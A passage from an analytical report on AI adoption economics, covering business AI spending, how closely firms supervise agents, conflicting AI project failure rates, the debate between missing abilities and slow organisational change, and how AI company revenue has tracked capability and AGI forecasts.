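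Part of the very large gap between the theoretical and observed shares may come from how each was measured. The theoretical share comes from researchers' 2023 ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The ratings didn't account for how often the model would be wrong, what its mistakes would cost or who would check them, so buyers might lose money by using AI for some of those tasks. The observed share understates total AI use because it leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT, Gemini and other models. Economists disagree about whether the rest of the gap exists because AI lacks the necessary abilities or because organisations are slow to adopt it.

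### Did business spending on AI fall?

In September 2026, Nolan wrote in a *Fortune* newsletter that businesses were spending less on AI. The figure behind this claim covered only the top 1% of AI spenders in Ramp's data, whose monthly spending per employee fell by 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp warned that the number could be volatile because the group was small, and that August holidays might have contributed to the drop.

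Falling prices alone could explain lower spending on AI. The average price of a million tokens in Ramp's data fell by 41% between March and August, from $1.15 to $0.68. If the fall was steady, prices dropped by about 10% a month, so a firm that used the same number of tokens in August as in July would have spent about 10% less. To spend as much in August as in March, it would have had to use 69% more tokens.

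The price fell partly because of buyers' choices. Kharazian told Nolan that companies were using more tokens but increasingly choosing cheaper models that were good enough for most of their work. The most expensive models' share of tokens had dropped from a peak of 53% to 45%. For a firm that has passed break-even with an older model, the extra reliability of a better one may not be worth a higher price.

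Total business spending on AI almost certainly rose over the summer. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter, despite price cuts that *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls aggressive, and Anthropic's total revenue grew by 45%. Spending may have been weak in August, but a general decline would have shown up in the quarterly totals.

### How far do firms let agents act alone?

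Most firms with working agents supervise them closely. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Among respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to check the outputs.

These percentages come from few answers, because every question was optional. Sixty people answered the question about steps and only 31 answered the one about evaluation, so the 74% is 23 people. The researchers found many respondents through their own professional networks and at events about agents. They finished collecting data in November 2025, about when Opus 4.5 came out, and firms may give agents more freedom now.

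According to the interviews, the teams were cautious because they couldn't easily check whether an agent was right. They could afford the best models, since running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the doctors and engineers whose work the agents supported. But 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback or trials that compared two versions. Many therefore limited the damage an agent could do. One team's agent investigates faults in a company's systems but can only write a report, which an engineer reads before changing anything. Only one team let its agent explore without a fixed plan, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests. In the break-even formula, these teams accepted a higher v to keep L small.

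More recent surveys by the technology outlet VentureBeat seem to show firms becoming more cautious. VentureBeat asked organisations whether they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review if the changes pass automatic tests, or were building towards this within a year. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that said yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Over the same month, the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

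About 118 of the August survey's 140 respondents worked at organisations with autonomous agents. With a random sample of 118, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If July's group was similar in size, a 12-point difference could arise by chance, but a 19-point difference would be unlikely to.

The samples weren't random, though. VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to take part, and different people answered each time. August had more respondents with the final say over AI purchases, but that can't explain the fall. In both months these people were more willing than the rest to let agents act alone, so having more of them should have raised the figure. Among them, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

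The groups also seem to have differed in less visible ways. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely change their software that fast, so August's survey probably reached a different set of firms. The two surveys are weak evidence of a trend, and a third or fourth would help show whether one exists.

The August survey is more useful as a rough picture of that month. Among organisations with autonomous agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it. The headline figure of 56% combines the two groups, so it greatly overstates how many already allowed such changes. Experience supports their caution. Of the organisations that test their AI before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then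 failed in front of customers. This isn't a failure rate, because a firm with one failure in a thousand releases counts the same as a firm with one in two.

### Why do failure rates for company AI projects conflict?

The best-known claim is that 95% of company AI projects fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA, a group that began at MIT. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use with a measurable effect.

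The 95% therefore includes organisations that never tried such a tool. Among those that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75%. The evidence is also thin. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it represents two or three successes. Many more organisations in the same report, about 40%, put a general-purpose chatbot into use.

Other headline figures differ because they count different things:

- A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND is a common source for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail. RAND was repeating earlier estimates. Its own research consisted of interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, so it couldn't measure how many do.
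- S&P Global Market Intelligence found in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. It surveyed more than 1,000 people in North America and Europe.
- Gartner, a technology research firm, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. This is a forecast, and the deadline hasn't arrived.
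- The Wharton School reported in October 2025 that about three quarters of some 800 leaders at large US companies saw a positive return on their spending on generative AI.

A company can count as a failure in a survey of abandoned projects and as a success in a survey of returns. Suppose it starts ten projects at $100,000 each, abandons nine, and saves $3 million with the tenth. Its project failure rate is 90%, but it has saved three times what it spent. Trying many cheap pilots and dropping most of them is a reasonable strategy when nobody can tell from a benchmark which ones will work.

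Of these studies, the S&P and Wharton surveys have the soundest samples, because they are large and asked people about their own companies. But S&P counted companies rather than projects, and the Wharton figure depends on executives' judgment of spending that many of them had approved. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed, and executives have less direct evidence than those developers did. Pan and colleagues deliberately studied agents that had reached users, so their results can't provide a failure rate either. To measure how often company AI projects fail, researchers would have to choose projects at random when they start, fix a definition of success and follow them all to the end, and none of these studies did that.

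## Is adoption held back by missing abilities or by slow organisations?

AI companies earn far more from coding than from most other office work. One explanation is that AI still lacks abilities that other jobs require. Another is that AI could already do much more in those jobs, but firms are slow to change how they operate.

An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right, because in both cases the firm doesn't buy. In the earlier tax example, an AI whose work is checked became cheaper than a person at about 96% reliability. Suppose a firm prepares 1,000 filings a year and would have to spend $100,000 reorganising its records, checks and staff before it could use the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the firm would lose money on the average filing, so it declines. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the firm would save about $23 per filing, but the reorganisation would take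 more than four years to pay for itself, so an impatient firm still declines. A new firm that designs its office around AI from the start has nothing to reorganise, so it would buy the 98% AI but still turn down the 90% one.

### The case for missing abilities

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that missing abilities hold back adoption. He dismisses slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for models that can't do most valuable work.

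Patel borrowed part of his argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who reasoned that skilled immigrants find work in a new economy almost immediately, so an AI with the same abilities should too. Patel added that the AI would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start another without the risk of a bad hire. Firms regularly hire people despite that risk, so he expected them to hire an AI with the same abilities at once.

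Patel thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answered that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job has hundreds of such small tasks. Training a model for each would cost too much, he argued, while a person can pick them up from a few corrections.

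Patel also noted that AI developers pay for practice environments in which models rehearse using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things by themselves. He accepted that for browsers and other common tools, it may be cheaper to teach a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately, but he did not accept this for knowledge specific to one company. A reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested that models might not need true continual learning if they became good enough at taking and consulting notes.

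Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, think several abilities are missing. In 2025 they told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that AI had gained a major ability roughly every three years, such as playing complex games, using language or reasoning. They thought it might still need others, such as staying coherent over long projects. Erdil added that people underestimate how much a job involves. Travel agents, for example, spend most of their time on things other than booking flights.

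The comparison with immigrants is weaker than it looks, because many immigrant doctors and lawyers have to requalify before they can practise, however skilled they are. Employment contracts, professional licences and liability rules also exist for people already, whereas a firm that uses an AI in place of a worker has to work out who is responsible for its mistakes.

Patel's argument from revenue has problems too. He reasoned that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what AI equivalent to those workers would earn. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annual revenue run rate of about $30 billion at the time, so the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. Because competition keeps prices down, even an AI that could replace every knowledge worker might earn its developers only a small part of those wages.

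### How Patel's outlook changed

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel changed his mind mainly because of progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high school competition problems. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. Patel thinks this kind of ability suits AI research even better than mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but AI developers mostly want to know whether a change improves a model, and they can test that by experiment. A system that tries huge numbers of ideas and combines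 methods from different fields could therefore make rapid progress without deep new theory.

Patel still thinks today's AI lacks basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that AI was worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. But he has changed his mind about how soon developers will give AI those abilities. In December 2025, he found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. He now expects roughly that to happen.

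One objection is that progress in AI research may be hard to measure. Cindy Wu, whom Patel quotes, argues that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replies that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. If Wu is right, AI could improve quickly on these measures and still edit video poorly.

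### The case for slow organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Princeton reliability study, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually.

They divide AI progress into three stages. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns those methods into useful products, and diffusion happens as people and firms decide to adopt the products. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, making a legal research tool from it is innovation, and getting law firms in general to use the tool is diffusion.

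Each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and lists different obstacles and measures for each stage:

| Stage | What slows it down | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | A capable model may not make a reliable product | Uplift studies |
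| Early adoption | People need time to learn, and some uses raise safety concerns | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change | Economic statistics |

A better model eases only some of these limits. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan also expects slow adoption to hold back invention. He argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as driverless cars did over decades on real roads. Recent progress in mathematics counts against this as a general rule, because a computer can check proofs without customers. His argument may still hold for work where only customers can judge the result.

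The share of people with access to AI can also overstate how much they use it. Narayanan cites figures suggesting that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about a quarter more productive during the hours they used AI.

In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly. They added that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This is consistent, but it means that only the speed of adoption, not benchmark scores, can test their main claim.

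The two sides now agree on much of what AI can do today. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But they still think human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than ability does. The main disagreement is therefore about what will happen once AI can do open-ended work. Patel expects firms to hire it immediately, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to take years to reorganise.

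### Spending first and gaining later

Reorganisation can lower a firm's productivity before raising it above its old level, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm of 100 people produces $10 million of work a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to clean up records, write tests and retrain colleagues, and annual output falls to $9 million. The new methods then raise it to $11 million a year. The firm is $2 million behind after two years and recovers the loss only at the end of the fourth. A survey in the second year would find that AI had cut the firm's productivity by 10%. National statistics can show a similar dip, because they count the wages of those ten people but don't count better procedures as output.

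Narayanan gives the example of factory electrification. Many owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

The dip should get shallower as more firms adopt a technology. The Diff's *Technological Progress is a Stack of S-Curves*, a newsletter article on how economies absorb new technology, explains that the usefulness of many tools depends on what everyone else uses. An analyst who shares a financial model in an unfamiliar format makes extra work for colleagues until that format becomes the default. Late adopters can also hire people who already know the new methods.

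The J-curve could explain why many company AI projects show no return, but a manager could also use it to excuse any failing project by saying the gains will come later. To make that claim testable, a firm would have to state in advance what it is building and when it expects the gains.

Evidence for the dip is mixed. At the software company with 802 developers, the gain from AI built up over nine months, which fits a long period of learning, but there was no initial dip. Part of the burden of adopting AI may have fallen on the reviewers, whose workload doubled.

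### Each new ability may start its own adoption curve

Both explanations could be right at different times. Adoption of a technology often follows an S-curve, in which use grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off once most of the likely users have it. You and Bye leave open whether each new level of AI ability starts another such curve or whether demand for AI as a whole will level off.

If each new ability starts its own adoption curve, the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 started one, and the coding agents of late 2025 started another. You and Bye suggest that agents that can complete large projects, or automate office work outside coding, could start more. Each curve would then begin when a missing ability arrives, and how steeply it rises would depend on how quickly organisations adapt.

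The growth figures fit this account loosely. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew even faster in 2026. It nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. Growth could be starting to level off, but You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain for this kind of calculation.

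### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations on four points:

| Question | If missing abilities are the main limit | If slow organisations are the main limit | If each ability starts its own curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does an improved model gain users? | At once, if it gains an ability that buyers lacked | Slowly, however good it is | In a burst that later fades |
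| Do new firms outpace old ones? | Not by much, since neither can buy the missing ability | Yes, because they have less to change | Yes, early in each curve |
| Would revenue keep growing if models stopped improving? | Only briefly | For many years | Until the existing curves level off |
| Does use spread beyond coding? | Only when AI gains the abilities other jobs need | Gradually, and last where law and habit resist most | In jumps, one kind of work at a time |

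### Does an improved model gain users quickly?

Some improved models have gone largely unused long after their release. Nearly a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Use then rose sharply with GPT-5, which could switch to such reasoning automatically. Neither a missing ability nor slow institutions can explain the delay, because the ability already existed and a change in the product was enough to increase use.

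Doctors seem a better example of a profession that is slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But the models of that time may not have been good enough, and the survey came before today's agents.

Adoption inside AI companies has been much faster. Patel reports that the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers increased their coding-agent use from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic says Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development work in February and more than 26% in August. One would expect such increases if ability had been the main limit. But these companies are young, build the tools themselves and have every reason to use them, so they face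 few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their experience shows that an organisation can change in months, but a hospital or a bank may still take years.

### Do new firms outpace old ones?

The most informative test would compare new and old firms in the same trade, because both can buy the same models. If start-up accounting firms served far more clients per employee than established firms with similar clients, slow organisations would probably be holding adoption back. If the start-ups needed as many employees per client, AI would probably lack abilities the work requires. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

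Existing data don't settle whether missing abilities or slow organisations hold back adoption. Ramp's customers, many of them young technology companies, report much higher AI adoption than firms in the Census Bureau's survey, but the two sources measure adoption differently. At the 802-developer company, AI raised output much more in newer code repositories than in older ones. Management and AI policy were presumably much the same for both, so a slow organisation probably doesn't explain the difference. The old code may depend on unwritten knowledge that people pick up over years, which would support Patel's argument. It may also just be messier, in which case tidying it could close part of the gap.

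### Would revenue keep growing if models stopped improving?

Models have never stopped improving for long enough to tell whether missing abilities or slow organisations hold back adoption. You and Bye think that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then freezes, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Wider use of existing models would then have to more than triple revenue on its own. They offer no calculation to support this.

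Even if AI stopped gaining abilities, the effect on revenue would take time to appear. Suppose AI gains one major ability a year, and annual revenue from each ability grows by $25 billion a year until it levels off at $100 billion. When there are four abilities, aged one, two, three and four years, they bring in $250 billion a year in total. A year later, revenue would be $350 billion if progress continued and $325 billion, only 7% less, if it stopped. Without further progress, it would level off at $400 billion two years after that.

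Ramp's data are weak evidence that existing abilities still have room to spread. Its customers used more tokens during 2026 while the most expensive models' share of those tokens fell, so many buyers were finding new uses for models below the frontier. But cheap models also improve, and lower prices encourage use, so not all of this growth comes from existing abilities spreading.

Revenue has also grown faster than Patel expected. In December 2025 he predicted that by 2030 developers would have made significant progress on continual learning and models would start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. By August 2026, according to an Exponential View estimate cited by You and Bye, the whole generative AI market was already approaching $200 billion a year, although Patel still considers continual learning unsolved. Existing kinds of ability were evidently worth more than he had thought.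 Besiroglu set a higher threshold in 2025, when he told Patel that $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI would not greatly change his view but $500 billion would.

### Does use spread beyond coding?

All three explanations can account for the success of coding agents. A project's files contain much of the context an agent needs, so it has less to learn on the job. Programmers change tools often and need no licence to try a new one. And coding may be the first kind of office work in which agents became good enough to start a new adoption curve.

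Other jobs distinguish the two explanations more clearly. Patel runs a small business, is enthusiastic about AI and could change how his videos are edited tomorrow without asking a regulator. He still can't replace his editor, so the obstacle is a missing ability. Radiology seems to show the opposite. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan notes that the profession is now projected to grow for decades, and that this is apparently not due to any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Erdil's point about travel agents offers another possible explanation, that reading scans is only part of the work and AI can't yet do the rest.

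General office assistants are a more direct test. In the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a commenter reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Claude Cowork gained users quickly, but Ramp's economist doesn't think any product has yet made most office workers much more productive. That may be because no product is capable of it yet, or because firms haven't learned to use the ones they have.

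Video games may provide a better test in 2027. Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that he would substantially revise his view if AI could finish a game for which it had little or no training data. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by 2027, though his median date for full automation is still 2040. If AI can learn new games by 2027 and firms still make little use of it outside coding, missing abilities will be a much less convincing explanation for slow adoption.

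## How closely has AI revenue followed capability?

If new abilities bring in new customers, revenue should rise with capability, and some forecasters use it to estimate when AI will automate programming or research. Both have climbed steeply since 2023. These are the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, in billions of dollars a year:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
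| Start of 2025 | about 5.6 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Start of 2026 | about 21 | 9 | 30 |
| August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 |
| Autumn 2026 | about 50 | about 80 | about 130 |

Epoch AI collected the earliest figures from press reports and treats each as uncertain by about 30%. The totals from the start of 2025 to August 2026 come from You and Bye. Anthropic's run rate at the end of October is an estimate by Sacra, and OpenAI's at the end of November comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

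Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and they show that the leaked revenue figures were roughly right. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*. In the first three quarters of 2026 it was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion. The second-quarter figure is $46 billion when annualized, close to the $47 billion run rate that Fortune (2026) had reported for May. The third-quarter figure is $68 billion when annualized, which fits a run rate that rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $80 billion at the end of October.

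OpenAI is still private, but its third-quarter revenue of just over $10 billion also fits its August run rate of over $40 billion. The run rate is partly a forecast, though. Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products.

### Does the accounting difference matter?

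Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI doesn't. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic records the platforms' share as a sales expense, so its method raises its revenue but not its profit.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). However, Anthropic's figure includes the cut that cloud platforms keep from their sales, while OpenAI's method excludes it. Those sales supply nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. If the platforms kept a hypothetical 20%, Anthropic's revenue would be about $15.3 billion under OpenAI's method, still 1.5 times OpenAI's. They would have to keep about 80% to eliminate the lead. Growth rates are safer to compare than revenue levels, because Anthropic's revenue grows at the same rate under either method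 as long as the cloud share and the platforms' cut stay constant.

### Growth slowed in the second half of 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The third quarter was also the first in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below the company's target.

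A few months of slower growth are weak evidence that a trend has ended. Epoch AI fitted constant growth rates of 3.4 times a year to OpenAI's revenue and ten times a year to Anthropic's, and projected that Anthropic would catch up in August 2026 at about $43 billion. It also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to seven times a year after July 2025. Anthropic then more than tripled its run rate in one quarter and passed $43 billion by May. Mowshowitz expects its growth to pick up again in the last quarter of 2026.

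### Ten times the revenue for every 15 points

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, links revenue directly to capability. In a mid-2026 update it found that the leading AI company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the score that combines many benchmarks. If revenue is R₀ when the index is at E₀, then at a score of E it is

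R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

Each extra point therefore raises revenue by about 17%. The project put the best models at 161 points and the rate of progress at 15 points a year. If 161 points corresponds to the $65 billion run rate Anthropic had reached by the end of July, the leading company would have a run rate of $650 billion one year later. The forecasters don't expect this, as they think growth will soon slow, and their median estimates put current growth at five to seven times a year.

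The formula has already overestimated revenue once, though the test was harsh. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September. Under the formula, that five-point gain should multiply revenue by 2.15, bringing the leading company to about $140 billion. Anthropic, which still led in revenue, was at about $80 billion by the end of October. Customers may need more than a few weeks to start paying for a better model, and the formula doesn't account for any delay.

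A larger weakness is that the relationship is based on little history. The leading company's revenue run rate went from $210 million at the start of 2023 to $65 billion in July 2026, which is about two and a half tenfold increases. The many figures journalists reported in between all lie on one rising curve, so they are not separate tests of the relationship.

Capability and revenue have also both risen over time, and any two quantities that grow steadily will appear to move together. If the index rises 15 points a year and revenue rises tenfold a year, revenue will rise tenfold for every 15 points even if neither affects the other. The result also varies by company. At 15 points a year, Anthropic's tenfold annual growth matches the formula, but OpenAI's growth of 3.4 times a year means a tenfold rise for every 28 points. Both companies sold models close to the frontier, so the difference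 must come largely from something other than capability.

The formula also counts revenue growth from other causes as growth in capability. Suppose a developer uses 30% of its computing power to serve customers and the rest for research. If it has enough demand to raise that share to 60%, its revenue can double with the same models. The formula would count this as a gain of 4.5 ECI points. Charging more for each unit of computing power would also inflate the estimate. The AI Futures Project acknowledges both problems and tries to adjust for them by judgment when choosing its growth rate.

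Diffusion can have the same effect. In the earlier example of a company with four AI abilities at different stages of adoption, revenue rose from $250 billion to $325 billion in the year after progress stopped. The formula would count that increase as 1.7 points of progress.

### Three methods that agree

The AI Futures Project uses revenue in one of its three methods for predicting when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The other two methods use time horizons and coding uplift, and all three gave similar dates.

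The simplest version of the uplift method extrapolates from how much AI speeds up coding now. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that AI makes coding twice as fast, which is an uplift of 2, or a gain of 1 over working without it. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of about 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the present uplift were only 1.2, close to the higher estimate in METR's second developer trial, it would take about 33 months.

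Kokotajlo treats the agreement between the three methods as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but the methods are only partly independent. Each estimates how capable an Automated Coder must be, then uses the same model of computing power and software progress to determine when AI will reach that level. An error in that model would shift all three dates together.

The same people also chose the inputs for all three methods, including a guess at how much the leading company would earn when the Automated Coder arrived. With one exception, they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Some of the evidence also overlaps. The uplift estimate uses surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the revenue estimate uses Anthropic's sales, a large part of which comes from the coding tools those employees use.

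With rapid revenue growth, forecasters could also disagree enormously about how much revenue an Automated Coder implies and still give dates that look close together. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold overestimate of the required revenue delays the predicted date by only 15 months.

### From revenue to AGI

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, has used revenue to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive very soon. He says AI would count as AGI if removing it would slow AI research more than removing the people would. His argument runs:

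1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at that rate.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company's revenue will be between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. At tenfold growth, Anthropic would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI should arrive between those dates.

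Larsen doubted the first premise and expected growth to slow at some point. He preferred revenue to benchmarks because it tracks AI's effects in the real world, and because it is hard to say what benchmark score would amount to AGI.

Critics object that it is circular to infer AGI from projected AI revenue. They argue that a company could earn $10 trillion a year from AI only if its AI could do a large share of the world's work, so predicting that revenue already assumes something like AGI. One critic compared the argument to seeing a puppy double in size in a few weeks, projecting that it will become a giant, and concluding that it must be a mutant.

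Larsen's defenders reply that dogs have a known size limit, but there is no comparable reason why AI could not eventually do most human work. They also point out that the argument can be restated without the term AGI, as the claim that Anthropic's AI will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if it keeps growing at its present rate. The growth so far is evidence for that claim.

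Revenue that has already arrived can reasonably change a forecast of AGI, although the critics are right that projected revenue is not a separate reason to expect it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will keep improving until it can do most work. They give another year of tenfold revenue growth a 50% chance if AI will improve that far, and a 10% chance if it won't. After such a year, they should raise their estimate from 10% to about 36%. If growth stalled instead, they should lower it.

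Anthropic's revenue run rate grew almost ninefold between the start of 2026 and the end of October, close to the pace Larsen described. But from the end of July to the end of October it rose only from $65 billion to $80 billion, a rate of about 2.3 times a year. If that rate continued, it would not reach $10 trillion until 2032.

Computing power is another obstacle to tenfold growth. A developer whose computing capacity triples in a year must earn more than three times as much from each unit of capacity to increase its revenue tenfold. It can do this for a while by moving capacity from research to serving customers, but eventually it would have to charge customers more for the same computing power while competitors are cutting prices.

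### Why high revenue doesn't imply AGI

A company that built AGI and sold it without restrictions would probably earn vast sums, but AI companies could also earn vast sums without building it. The software company with 802 developers spent $856 a month per developer on Claude Code. If employers spent as much on AI for each of 100 million office workers, AI companies would earn about $1 trillion a year. That would require agents as useful to accountants and lawyers as today's are to programmers, but not an AI that could run a research laboratory or do every part of an accountant's job.

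The size of a company's revenue alone is an even weaker sign of capability. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year by selling a large share of what people already buy. An AI company could similarly take in money that firms now spend on other software or outside contractors.

The speed of revenue growth is better evidence of AI's capability than the amount of revenue. An AI not much better than today's might bring in trillions of dollars after a decade or more, as firms reorganised and other companies built products around it. If revenue reached $10 trillion by 2029, there would have been little time for those changes, so the AI would probably have to be able to replace workers directly. Larsen's argument is therefore strongest over the next two or three years.

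### Forecasters underestimated both

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that most forecasts were too low, for both revenue and benchmarks. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

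| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Run rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
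| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |

Anthropic's revenue grew faster than the company itself expected. According to investor reports cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic expected revenue to grow fourfold or less in 2026, which would have meant a run rate of at most $36 billion by the end of the year. Around the start of June, it told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and the run rate reached $65 billion.

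These errors are what one would expect if capability drives revenue, since people who underestimate capability should also underestimate revenue. But the two errors didn't always go together, so someone who had known the benchmark scores in advance could still have been badly wrong about revenue. Todd's mathematics forecast was far too low, while his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimates that overall progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described, but the largest company's revenue was well above what it described.

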